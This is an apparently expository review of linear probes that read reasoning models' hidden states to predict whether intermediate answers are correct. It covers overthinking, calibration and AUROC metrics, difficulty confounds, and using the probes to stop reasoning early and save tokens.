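# Linear probes for answer correctness in reasoning models, and their use to cut token use

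## Reasoning traces, hidden states and probes

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 made the design widely known in 2024 and 2025. The long text helps on hard questions in mathematics, science and programming. It also takes a lot of computing, because the model produces it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and much of it often comes after the model has written the right answer. A linear probe for answer correctness is a small classifier that uses the numbers a model computes internally to estimate the probability that the current answer is right. A separate program, the controller, could use that probability to end the reasoning early or to decide how much computing a question gets.

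### The reasoning trace and its intermediate answers

The reasoning trace is the text a model writes between the question and the final answer. In the notation of *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a model given a prompt x writes a trace of T tokens, then a special token that marks the end of thinking, then the final answer. Early exit means inserting the end-of-thinking token at some position t before T, so that the model answers from only the first t tokens of the trace.

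They also print a trace that shows why this could be useful. The problem is to find the inverse of 997 modulo 1000, which is the number that gives a remainder of 1 when it is multiplied by 997 and the result is divided by 1000. The model, gpt-oss-20b, rewrites 997 as −3 modulo 1000 and gets 333. It multiplies 997 by 333, gets 332,001, and gives 333 as the answer again. It then writes "But double-check", derives the answer by a different method (the extended Euclidean algorithm), and gets 333 once more.

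Each of those 333s is an intermediate answer, meaning an answer to the original question that the model states partway through the trace and may still revise. Here they all agree, but on harder questions they often differ. The model may give several wrong answers before a right one, or reach a right answer and then abandon it.

To find intermediate answers, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split traces into paragraphs and start a new chunk wherever a paragraph contains a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check". They then merge chunks until each one contains an answer. For an 8-billion-parameter model, 491 questions from MATH, a set of school competition problems, produced 3,380 chunks, or nearly seven per question. Thirty questions from AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, produced 323. The method depends on the phrases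 particular models use, so it would miss a change of approach that a model doesn't mark with one of them.

### Overthinking

Researchers use "overthinking" to mean reasoning that continues when it no longer helps. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gave the early and often repeated example. Asked for 2 plus 3, the model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 13 solutions in 901 tokens. The first solution already had the answer and took 39 tokens, about 4% of the total. The pattern was milder on ordinary benchmarks, where both models studied typically wrote two to four solutions per question. When a response contained a right answer, the first solution had it in more than 92% of cases.

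Those models are old now, but the behaviour has outlived them. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, measured it on six open models with questions from mathematics, graduate-level science and programming. They sampled 16 traces per question, cut each trace at steps of roughly 256 tokens, and at every cut had the model answer 16 times from the text so far. Write P(k) for the share of right answers after k steps and L(k) for the number of tokens used by then. Let k* be the earliest cut at which P reaches its highest value, and n the last step. They then compute two quantities for each trace:

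- overthinking ratio = 1 − L(k*)/L(n), the share of the trace that comes after the best point
- accuracy degradation = P(k*) − P(n), the accuracy lost by going on to the end

Averaged over models and benchmarks, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after the best point, and accuracy at the end was 9.03 percentage points lower than at that point. Benchmarks with a larger share of tokens after the best point did not necessarily lose more accuracy. On the MATH problems, 78.8% of the tokens came after it and accuracy fell by 1.83 points, while on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, 61.4% came after it and accuracy fell by 16.98 points.

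The 9-point loss probably overstates the harm somewhat. Each of the many cuts has only 16 sampled answers, so the highest observed share of correct answers will sometimes be high by chance, while the endpoint isn't selected for having a high share. No controller could recover the whole loss, since finding k* requires the answer key. But some loss is credible, and *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) supports this by also reporting traces that move from a right answer to a wrong one as the reasoning continues.

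*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) uses the model's own final answer, right or wrong, instead of an answer key. It finds the first step at which a trial answer matches that final answer. Between 41% and 52% of tokens came after this step, depending on the model. The step is close to answer commitment, the point after which the final answer no longer changes, but can come earlier because a model can reach an answer, drop it and come back. Neither point depends on whether the answer is correct, so a rule that stops at commitment saves tokens on wrong answers as well as right ones.

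It is less clear why models keep reasoning. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes excessive reasoning on trivial problems from a failure to stop once a correct answer has appeared, and cites cases where models discarded a correct answer supplied in the prompt and resumed reasoning. A fixed token limit seems unlikely to help much. Guan and colleagues found that two traces for the same question and model differed by 20 percentage points, on average, in their overthinking ratio. The right place to stop depends on the individual trace, so a good controller needs a signal it can read as the trace is generated.

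### Hidden states

One such signal may be present in the model's internal computation. A typical language model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector using the vectors of earlier tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the last layer's hidden state to compute the probability of each possible next token.

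*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) examines two models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A trace of 1,000 tokens from either model therefore yields 32,000 such vectors. Training shaped these numbers without anyone assigning them individual meanings, so researchers have to work out afterwards what they encode.

A study of answer correctness usually needs only a few of these vectors. Zhang and colleagues use the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each chunk. By that token, the model has processed the question, the earlier reasoning and the answer it just wrote. The model has to compute this vector to continue writing, so reading it requires no extra text.

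### The linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid converts a total of 0 to a probability of 0.5, large positive totals to values near 1, and large negative totals to values near 0. For a toy hidden state of three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = 0.2, the weighted sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1. Adding b gives 1.3, and the sigmoid of 1.3 is about 0.79. A probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has only 4,097 values to learn, compared with billions in a large model.

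Those values come from labelled examples. The researcher runs the model on questions with known answers, finds the intermediate answers, and marks each one right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0). Zhang and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to extract the answer in each chunk and compare it with the answer key. This method requires questions whose answers can be marked, so it suits mathematics and multiple choice better than essays. Any marking errors become part of the probe's training data.

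Training then adjusts w and b, but not the language model, to make a penalty as small as possible. The standard penalty, cross-entropy, is −log p for a right answer and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one. An output of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.11 if the answer is right and 2.3 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties.

Strong models are right most of the time on familiar benchmarks (about 77% of the chunks in the MATH example above), so a probe could score fairly well on accuracy by labelling every chunk right. Zhang and colleagues counter this by weighting right and wrong examples differently, but the weighting also shifts the probe's outputs. Suppose that among similar hidden states a share q of the answers are right, and that a right example counts c times as much as a wrong one. The penalty is then smallest when the probe outputs p = cq/(cq + 1 − q), not p = q.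 With q = 0.77 and c = 0.3, which roughly evens out the classes, the best output is 0.50. The weighting keeps the scores in the same order, but without a correction they no longer match how often the answers are right. Zhang and colleagues include an adjustable factor in the weight, which can undo part of the shift.

The probe is kept simple because a larger network, though it would often score higher, might work out for itself whether the answer is correct. For example, if a hidden state encodes the numbers in a question and the proposed answer, a large enough network could learn to redo the arithmetic and compare. Its success wouldn't show whether the model had represented the answer as correct. A weighted sum can't multiply two of its inputs together, so it can only detect what the model already represents in a simple form. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) raises the same concern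 that larger probes may "learn the task", and adds that they need more training data.

*Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's (2021) critical review of the method, describes a control that checks for part of this. Hewitt and Liang train the same probe on randomised labels. If it still does well, it has enough capacity to memorise, and its score on the real labels deserves less trust. Linear probes tended to pass this test, while larger ones tended to fail. Azaria and Mitchell ran a version of it on their probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers. Accuracy on the training data was 86.4% with the true labels and 62.5% with shuffled ones.

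Not everyone prefers simple probes. Belinkov also reports the argument of Pimentel and colleagues that anyone who wants to know how much information a hidden state contains should use the most powerful probe available. That seems right, but only in a very weak sense of "contains". The question and the answer together determine whether the answer is right, so a perfect mathematician could always work out correctness by reading them. A simple probe is more informative about what a model represents. For saving tokens, the choice of probe hardly matters, provided it takes little compute and its output is reliable.

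### Three ways to score a probe

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a probe when most answers are right, so studies also report other measures. These can be computed from the invented scores below for six intermediate answers. Probe B ranks the answers in the same order as probe A but gives them different scores.

| Intermediate answer | Marked as | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.95 | 0.78 |
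| 2 | right | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 4 | right | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 6 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.05 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Three right and three wrong answers make nine pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in every pair except that of answers 3 and 4, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Both probes have the same AUROC because it depends only on the order of the scores.

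Calibration error, usually expected calibration error (ECE), measures how far the probabilities are from the observed frequencies. The scores are grouped into bands, here 0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4 and so on, with a score on a boundary going into the upper band. The calibration error is the average gap between each band's average score and its share of right answers, weighted by the number of answers in the band. Probe A's top band holds four answers with an average score of 0.875, and 75% of them are right, so the gap is 0.125. The band below holds two answers with an average score of 0.65, and neither is right, so the gap is 0.65. Probe A's calibration error is (4 × 0.125 + 2 × 0.65)/6 = 0.30. Probe B's upper four scores average 0.75, which equals the share that are right. Its lower two average 0.075, and neither answer is right, so its calibration error is 0.025.

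The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better. For probe A the squares are 0.0025, 0.01, 0.7225, 0.04, 0.49 and 0.36, which average 0.27. Probe B gets 0.12. An uninformative probe that always output 0.5 would get 0.25, so probe A does worse than that despite its good AUROC. The Brier score depends on both ranking and calibration, so it is a decent overall measure, but a bad score could come from either.

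This difference affects when a controller with a fixed threshold stops. Suppose it stops whenever the probability is at least 0.85, which is meant to ensure that no more than 15% of accepted answers are wrong. With probe A, it accepts answers 1, 2 and 3, and one of the three is wrong. With probe B, it accepts none of the six, which is appropriate because none warranted that much confidence.

Choosing the threshold on labelled examples can compensate for bad calibration. Azaria and Mitchell did this with 245 sentences that one of their models had written. Their classifier, using the 28th layer, had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 64% at the default threshold of 0.5, because it called too many plausible sentences true. They used 30% of the sentences to choose a better threshold, about 0.88, and accuracy on the rest was 71%. This method requires labelled examples of the kind of question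 the controller will handle. Without them, the threshold can be badly wrong even when the probe ranks answers well. For example, a probe that Zhang and colleagues trained on logic puzzles reached an AUROC of 0.81 on AIME but had a calibration error of 0.31.

### From grammar to truth

Probing is older than reasoning models. Belinkov traces it to studies from 2015 onwards that trained classifiers on the internal vectors of language systems to predict grammatical properties, such as a word's part of speech or a sentence's tense. Later studies trained probes to predict whether a statement is true.

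In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained a linear probe on models' hidden states without using any labels. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and the probe gave each a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. The training penalty was [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)². The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. Giving both statements 0.5 would satisfy that, so the second term pushes one of the probabilities towards 0. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a linear probe trained with labels.

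When Burns and colleagues used misleading prompts, which put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of their probe on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The hidden states still separated true from false even though the model's answers had become less accurate. But the method may not find knowledge as such. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that it removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, their wording, and treats the next most prominent one as truth, though it may be something else.

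Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's hidden states as it processed statements labelled true or false. The 6,084 statements covered six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, and they always tested the classifier on a topic left out of its training. Average accuracy was 71% with one model and 83% with another, where guessing gives 50%. These figures are for the best of five layers, chosen using the test results, so they slightly overstate the method's accuracy. With the second model, accuracy ranged from 92% on cities to 69% on chemical elements. Asking the first model directly whether a statement was true, with a few worked examples in the prompt, was only about 54% accurate.

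Work on short factual statements established that hidden states can carry information about truth that a model's replies do not reliably show. Such statements are very different from the intermediate answers in a page of algebra.

Belinkov's warning about probes applies to all of this work. A probe is trained separately from the model it reads, so a good score shows that a property can be decoded from the hidden states but does not show whether the model uses it. The experiments he reviews give mixed evidence on whether models use the properties that probes find. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to alter a model's hidden states, which improved its grammar on examples designed to test subject-verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical information from hidden states and found that losing an easily decoded property did not always hurt the model much. Ravichander, Belinkov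 and Hovy found that probes could decode properties that models did not need for their training task.

Hidden states could carry a correctness signal that the model does not use when deciding whether to continue reasoning. This would fit well with overthinking, and a controller outside the model could still use the signal. To support the claim that the model judges its own answers, researchers would have to change the signal and observe a change in behaviour.

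The first question is whether hidden states represent correctness itself or only something that tends to accompany it, such as an easy problem. A controller for general use also needs a probe that works on topics, datasets and perhaps models other than the ones it was trained on. The controller's practical value depends on how many tokens it saves and how many correct answers it loses as a result.

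## Probes tested on the kind of question they were trained on

The simplest test of a correctness probe is to train it on some questions from a dataset and score it on other questions from the same dataset. Zhang and colleagues did this in April 2025 with six open reasoning models and four datasets. Their probes ranked correct intermediate answers above incorrect ones fairly reliably in mathematics and less reliably in logic puzzles. Later studies of other models also find that hidden states contain information about success, though none repeats the experiment exactly.

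### Models, questions and probes

Five of the six models belong to the R1-Distill series, which DeepSeek made by further training Llama and Qwen models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on reasoning text that DeepSeek-R1 had generated. The sixth, QwQ-32B, learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results instead of giving it text to imitate. Including it is useful because a signal found only in the distilled models might come from the DeepSeek-R1 text they were all trained on.

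Three of the datasets are mathematical: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH and AIME. The fourth, KnowLogic, has 5,400 machine-generated multiple-choice puzzles that need logic and everyday knowledge. The AIME training questions came from the 1983 to 2024 competitions, and the test questions came from 2025. No training set had more than 1,000 questions, but the models produced several intermediate answers to each question. The five distilled models produced between 4,181 and 9,030 labelled chunks per training set.

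Zhang and colleagues split and labelled the traces as described earlier, and discarded every trace longer than 30,000 tokens. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, this removed 5 of the 30 AIME test questions. The discarded traces probably include some of the worst overthinking, where a controller that stops reasoning early would be most useful.

Zhang and colleagues searched over probes with no hidden layer, which are linear, and probes with a hidden layer of 16 or 32 units. Combined with the options for three other settings, this gave 216 versions for each pair of model and dataset. They ranked the versions by accuracy on a held-out fifth of the training data and, from the top ten, chose the one with the smallest hidden layer.

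Of the 24 selected probes, 15 were linear, eight had 16 hidden units and one had 32. The selection rule favours linear probes, so in those 15 cases a linear probe was among the ten best versions, though not necessarily the best. In the other nine cases, all ten of the best versions had a hidden layer, although a linear one may have come close. These nine cases are spread over all four datasets. All four probes for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B were linear, compared with only one for the smaller Qwen-1.5B. A weighted sum of the hidden state therefore seems enough in most cases, but the evidence is weaker than it would be if every probe had been linear from the start.

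### Scores on each dataset

Zhang and colleagues give the most detail for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on KnowLogic. They also report an AUROC above 0.9 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME, and generally better results for larger models. Their appendix has tables for the other five models, but each table repeats the R1-Distill-Llama-8B values for GSM8K, MATH and KnowLogic to two decimal places. This is almost certainly a copying error, so readers can't use those tables to compare models on the kind of question the probes were trained on.

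The calibration figures differ by model. For each dataset, the table gives the range across models and the share of right answers in the training data. The shares cover only the five distilled models.

| Dataset | Right answers in training data | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 64–84% | 0.01–0.05 | 0.07–0.17 |
| MATH | 68–84% | 0.03–0.13 | 0.09–0.14 |
| AIME | 26–55% | 0.08–0.14 | 0.10–0.18 |
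| KnowLogic | 21–58% | 0.03–0.10 | 0.15–0.23 |

The results are slightly weaker than Zhang and colleagues' summary of AUROCs above 0.7 and calibration errors below 0.1. The KnowLogic AUROC given above is 0.67, and three of the 24 calibration errors are 0.13 or 0.14. Most of the probabilities were still close to the observed frequencies. Zhang and colleagues used them with a fixed threshold to end stored traces early, which saved up to 24% of tokens.

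The adjustable factor in the class weighting seems to explain the good calibration. On GSM8K, 71% of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's training chunks were correct, so balancing the classes would give each correct example a weight of 0.41. The search picked a factor of 3.0, which raised that weight to 1.23. Correct and incorrect examples then counted almost equally, and the probe's best output stayed close to the true share of correct answers.

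A probe can easily have a low calibration error even if it barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A probe that always output 0.8 would be perfectly calibrated on a test set where 80% of answers were right. QwQ-32B's probe on GSM8K may be close to this. Its calibration error was only 0.03, and it labelled 99% of the right answers correctly. But its macro F1 score, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, was only 0.49, which means it identified hardly any of the wrong ones.

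The accuracy figures need a similar check. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy, precision (the share of answers labelled right that are right) and recall (the share of right answers that the probe labels right). Together these three numbers fix the approximate share of right answers in the test set, and so the accuracy of a trivial rule that always gives the more common label. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B the comparison looks like this:

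| Dataset | AUROC | Probe accuracy | Right answers in test set (approx.) | Accuracy of the trivial rule (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 77% | 71% | 71% |
| MATH | 0.84 | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| AIME | 0.80 | 85% | 12% | 88% |
| KnowLogic | 0.67 | 62% | 45% | 55% |

The AIME probe has the highest accuracy of the four, but it is the only one less accurate than the trivial rule. Its AUROC of 0.80 shows that it still ranked the answers usefully. Its threshold was the problem, because only about 12% of the test answers were right, compared with 35% in training. When the probe labeled an answer right, it was correct 37% of the time, so a controller that stopped at those answers would mostly have stopped at wrong ones. On the same competition, about half of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's test answers were right, and its probe was 91% accurate.

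### Thirty questions and 323 answers

The AIME results rest on few questions. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's 323 test chunks came from 30 questions, or about 11 chunks per question. Roughly 38 of those chunks had right answers, which is about the total number of chunks in three or four average traces. Qwen-32B's excellent result comes from 104 chunks and 25 questions.

Chunks from the same trace are not independent evidence, because they share a question and often repeat the same answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) treats hidden states from one chain as strongly correlated and keeps each question's states together when it splits its data. Its probes instead predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain of thought into a run without a chain of thought makes the model answer correctly, but the statistical problem is the same.

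A standard correction shows how much this can matter. If there are n chunks in total, m per question, and a correlation r between the probe's successes on two chunks from the same question, the data are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent chunks. With n = 323, m = 10.8 and an invented but plausible r of 0.5, this comes to 55. The margin of error on an accuracy of 85% then grows from about 4 percentage points to about 9. The MATH and GSM8K results are safer, since those test sets have roughly 500 and 1,300 questions.

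Zhang and colleagues kept the test questions separate from the training questions, so a probe could not raise its test score by memorising a trace. To choose between versions of the probe, however, they split the training chunks at random, which would put chunks from the same trace on both sides of the split. This would favour versions that had learned to recognise particular questions. It could have led them to choose a slightly worse probe, but it would not have inflated the final scores.

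Using the last layer may also have made their probes less accurate. Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, trained a separate probe on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that layers 14 and 16, near the middle, were among the best on all three of their datasets. The last layer mainly prepares the next token, so information about whether the answer is right could well be easier to read in earlier layers.

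### Reasoning models and ordinary chat models

Zhang and colleagues also tested a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model without long reasoning that has the same base as R1-Distill-Llama-8B. It writes one short solution to each MATH problem, so they treated the whole solution as a single chunk and read the hidden state at its last token. This probe ranked answers much less well than the reasoning model's probe and had higher calibration errors. To make the comparison fairer, they also scored the reasoning model's probe on final answers alone, and it still did better. They suggest that training on long chains of thought creates or strengthens the correctness signal.

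The experiment changes too much at once to establish that explanation, though the explanation may be correct. A reasoning trace often contains several attempts and checks, so by the end the model may have reached the same number by two different methods. A probe could pick up that agreement, which the chat model's short solution lacks. The amount of training data probably differed as well. The reasoning model's probe had 6,259 training chunks from 1,000 questions. The chat model produced one chunk per question, so under the same 1,000-question limit its probe had at most 1,000 examples to learn more than 4,000 weights from. A cleaner experiment would have both models process the same text and train both probes on the same number of examples.

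Other results also make it hard to attribute the signal to reasoning training. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.70 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.88 for a 7-billion-parameter R1 model, which fits the pattern. But it also reports 0.98 for Qwen2.5-72B, which is not a reasoning model.

### Prediction before the answer is written

A controller could save more tokens if it could predict whether an answer would be right before the model finished deriving it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on R1-Distill-Llama-8B with MATH problems. They labelled the hidden state at the end of every paragraph in a chunk by whether the answer at the end of that chunk was right, then trained a new probe on these examples.

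Accuracy rose steeply over the first tenth of the chunk, barely moved for most of the rest, and rose again over the last tenth. It was about 65% a tenth of the way through, 69% halfway through and 74% at the 95% mark, and it peaked at 79%. Calibration error was lowest, at 0.03, around 60% of the way through.

About 70% of the MATH test answers were right, so always predicting "right" would be about as accurate as the probe is halfway through a chunk. The probe still carries some information at that point, since its AUROC also climbs along the chunk, but the accuracy figures alone would not show this. Much of the useful signal seems to arrive in the last few paragraphs, when the model is close to writing the answer.

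Calling this prediction in advance is also problematic, because every chunk after the first follows an answer the model has already given, and the model often repeats that answer. A probe applied at the start of the fifth chunk might therefore be detecting whether the answer in the fourth was correct. Only about one in seven test chunks was the first in its trace, with no earlier answer to detect.

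*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem. It studies Ouro, a model that passes each token through the same layers several times. The probe reads Ouro's hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the response, and was tested only on the 412 responses, from 165 questions, that had not given an answer by then. It predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier based on the words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens, and 0.515 for a probe on surface features of the text.

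So Ouro's hidden states held information about success that these text classifiers did not capture. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so the margin of error is wide. The advantage over the word-based classifier was 0.118, with an interval from 0.032 to 0.206. According to the paper, the hidden states also do not beat every method of reading the visible text in comparisons across questions.

Another difficulty is that each trace gives only one outcome. Halfway through a solution, a model might have a 60% chance of getting the right answer, so labelling that state "right" or "wrong" adds noise that even a perfect probe couldn't remove. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) includes an alternative, which is to restart the model many times from the same point and use the share of restarts that reach the right answer as the label. This is a better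 target for a prediction made partway through, but it takes far more computing to produce.

### Prediction before the first token

Afzal and colleagues probed at an earlier point, after the model had read the question but before it had written anything. They used two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and three collections of mathematics problems: AQuA (multiple-choice algebra), Cn-k12 (Chinese school exercises) and Olympiad (competition problems). For each combination of model and collection, they picked 10,000 solutions for training and 1,000 for testing so that exactly half were right, which means accuracy can be compared directly with the 50% expected from guessing. Their probe was a nonlinear network with three hidden layers, the same kind that Azaria and Mitchell had used for true and false statements.

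They compared the probe with BERT, an older and much smaller language model that they trained to predict success from the text alone. The table shows the accuracy of both before the solution begins, and the probe's accuracy halfway through and at the end.

| Model and dataset | BERT, before | Probe, before | Probe, halfway | Probe, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA | 53.5% | 60.0% | 60.1% | 69.4% |
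| Llama, Cn-k12 | 66.2% | 69.1% | 67.2% | 70.9% |
| Llama, Olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 76.5% | 75.9% |
| Mistral, AQuA | 60.1% | 64.7% | 65.1% | 80.2% |
| Mistral, Cn-k12 | 65.5% | 67.1% | 67.8% | 71.4% |
| Mistral, Olympiad | 68.8% | 71.8% | 74.2% | 75.9% |

The probe beat BERT in all six cases before the first token, by 1.6 to 7.3 points. That gap supports the claim that the hidden state contains something BERT cannot get from the question, but it is fairly small. On average, BERT's margin over guessing was about three quarters of the probe's, so most of the predictive information was available in the wording of the question. The probe's figures may also be slightly too high, because Afzal and colleagues chose the best layers by their results on the test set.

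Including the solution in the probe's input improved accuracy less than one might expect. For Llama on Olympiad problems, the probe was as accurate before the solution as after it. The largest gain was for Mistral on AQuA, and most of it came in the last tenth of the solution, where accuracy rose from 67.4% to 80.2%. Afzal and colleagues noticed that Mistral's wrong solutions to these problems often included remarks that none of the options matched. They suggest that BERT used such remarks, and the probe may well have done so too.

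The marking was also imperfect, so some of the probe's apparent mistakes could be marking errors. GPT-4o mini labelled the training data. People marked the test solutions for Llama, and their verdicts agreed with GPT-4o mini's in 91% to 95% of cases. GPT-4o mini did all the marking for Mistral.

Afzal and colleagues then tested whether the model already has its answer when its success becomes predictable. They interrupted Llama on 100 problems per dataset and told it to answer immediately. On the Olympiad problems, this answer matched the model's eventual answer in only 28 cases when the model was interrupted halfway through its solution, and in 57 cases when it was interrupted 99% of the way through. But the probe had predicted success on this dataset with 76% accuracy before the model generated any text. The model's chance of success was therefore predictable long before it had settled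 on an answer, or at least before it could state that answer when asked.

In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado and Hawthorne (2025) trained linear probes on trivia questions, using models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They probed at the same point as Afzal and colleagues, after the question and before the answer. The probes predicted success on trivia and other tests of factual knowledge, but did worse on mathematical reasoning. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) interprets this as a sign that a model's confidence is harder to decode in mathematics. But Afzal and colleagues succeeded with probes trained on mathematics, so it is more likely that the hidden states encode success differently in mathematics and trivia, and that a probe has to learn the mathematical pattern from mathematical examples.

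Results from a newer reasoning model support this. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained linear probes on gpt-oss-20b, which has settings for low, medium and high reasoning effort, and again read the hidden states before the model wrote anything. For probes that trained and tested on the same dataset, the AUROCs were as follows:

| Dataset | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
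| MATH | 0.845 | 0.850 | 0.860 |
| GSM8K | 0.761 | 0.629 | 0.686 |
| AIME | 0.778 | 0.568 | 0.286 |

The last AIME figure is worse than guessing, but it is probably weak evidence about the hidden states. The model's AIME score rose from 62% at low effort to 96% at high effort, which left very few failures for the probe to learn from or detect. A related test on the same dataset at high effort, predicting whether the majority answer from five attempts would be right, gave an AUROC of 0.375 for a linear probe and 0.858 for a small neural network. Such a large gap between two probes on the same data most likely comes from having so few wrong answers. As models improve, researchers will need harder questions to test correctness probes at all. They also need open models, since companies do not usually let outsiders read a closed model's hidden states.

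On MATH, a probe that used only gpt-oss-20b's activations from processing the question reached an AUROC of about 0.85. Zhang and colleagues' probe on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which used the hidden state after the model had written its answer, reached 0.84 on the same benchmark. The models differ, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much the written answer improves a probe's score. But the first figure shows that a probe can score this high without using a written answer, perhaps by detecting which questions are easy for the model.

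## Controls: does the probe read correctness or something that goes with it?

A probe could predict correctness from how easy the question is, without detecting anything about the answer itself. It could also use wording that correlates with correctness, or how far the trace has progressed, if later answers tend to be right more often.

What a probe reads also matters for saving tokens. A question's difficulty doesn't change while the model works on it. A probe that read only difficulty could help a controller estimate how many tokens to allow for a question, but it couldn't detect that the model had just replaced a wrong answer with the right one.

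### How far difficulty alone can go

Suppose half the questions in a test set are easy, and the model gets 90% of its traces right on them. The other half are hard, and it gets 10% right. A score that knows only whether a question is easy or hard gives every trace on an easy question a 1 and every trace on a hard question a 0. To find its AUROC, draw one right trace and one wrong trace at random. Since 90% of the right traces come from easy questions and 90% of the wrong ones from hard questions, the pairs divide as follows:

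| Right trace comes from | Wrong trace comes from | Share of pairs | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy question | hard question | 0.81 | right trace |
| easy question | easy question | 0.09 | tie |
| hard question | hard question | 0.09 | tie |
| hard question | easy question | 0.01 | wrong trace |

Ties count as half, so the overall AUROC is 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90, even though the score contains no information about the individual trace. Two traces for the same question always tie, so the AUROC within any one question is exactly 0.5.

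Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, puts this into a formula. Let λ be the share of right-wrong pairs in which both traces answer the same question. Then

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between questions)

With one trace per question, λ is 0 and the pooled figure depends entirely on comparisons between different questions. Sampling more traces barely changes this. Ten traces for each of 100 questions from the example above give 500 right and 500 wrong traces, or 250,000 right-wrong pairs. Only 900 of those pairs share a question, so λ is 0.0036. If the score began to rank all 900 correctly, the pooled AUROC would rise by less than 0.002.

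The same applies to the MATH result of Zhang and colleagues. Their test set had 3,380 intermediate answers to 491 questions, and about 70% of the answers were right. Even if every question had the same number of intermediate answers, half of them right and half wrong, pairs from the same question would make up about 0.24% of the total. Uneven traces would raise that share somewhat, but it would stay small. The AUROC of 0.84 is therefore almost no evidence about whether the probe can rank two answers to the same question.

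Bulut also measured how well difficulty predicts success in practice, using 192,315 public DeepSeek-R1 solutions to 91,573 problems. Each solution's score was the share of the model's other solutions to the same problem that were correct. The AUROC was 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other solution. A controller couldn't use this score because computing it requires the answer key, but the score does about as well as many published probes without using anything from the trace being scored.

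*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) also gives direct evidence that a linear probe could pick up difficulty. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the difficulty of programming problems from hidden states during generation, after removing the part of both the hidden states and the difficulty ratings that trace length could predict. At their best layer and position, the probes still explained between 22% and 37% of the variation in difficulty, depending on the model. The lowest figure was for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which Zhang and colleagues also probed, and the highest was for Phi-4-Reasoning.

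### Predictions from the first four tokens

One control is to fix the mix of easy and hard questions. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David sampled 750 easy MATH questions (levels 1 and 2 of 5) and 750 hard ones (levels 4 and 5). Qwen3-8B, in reasoning mode, wrote one trace per question and correctly answered 85.1% of the easy questions and 32.1% of the hard ones. After four tokens of the trace, a linear probe on the last layer predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.84.

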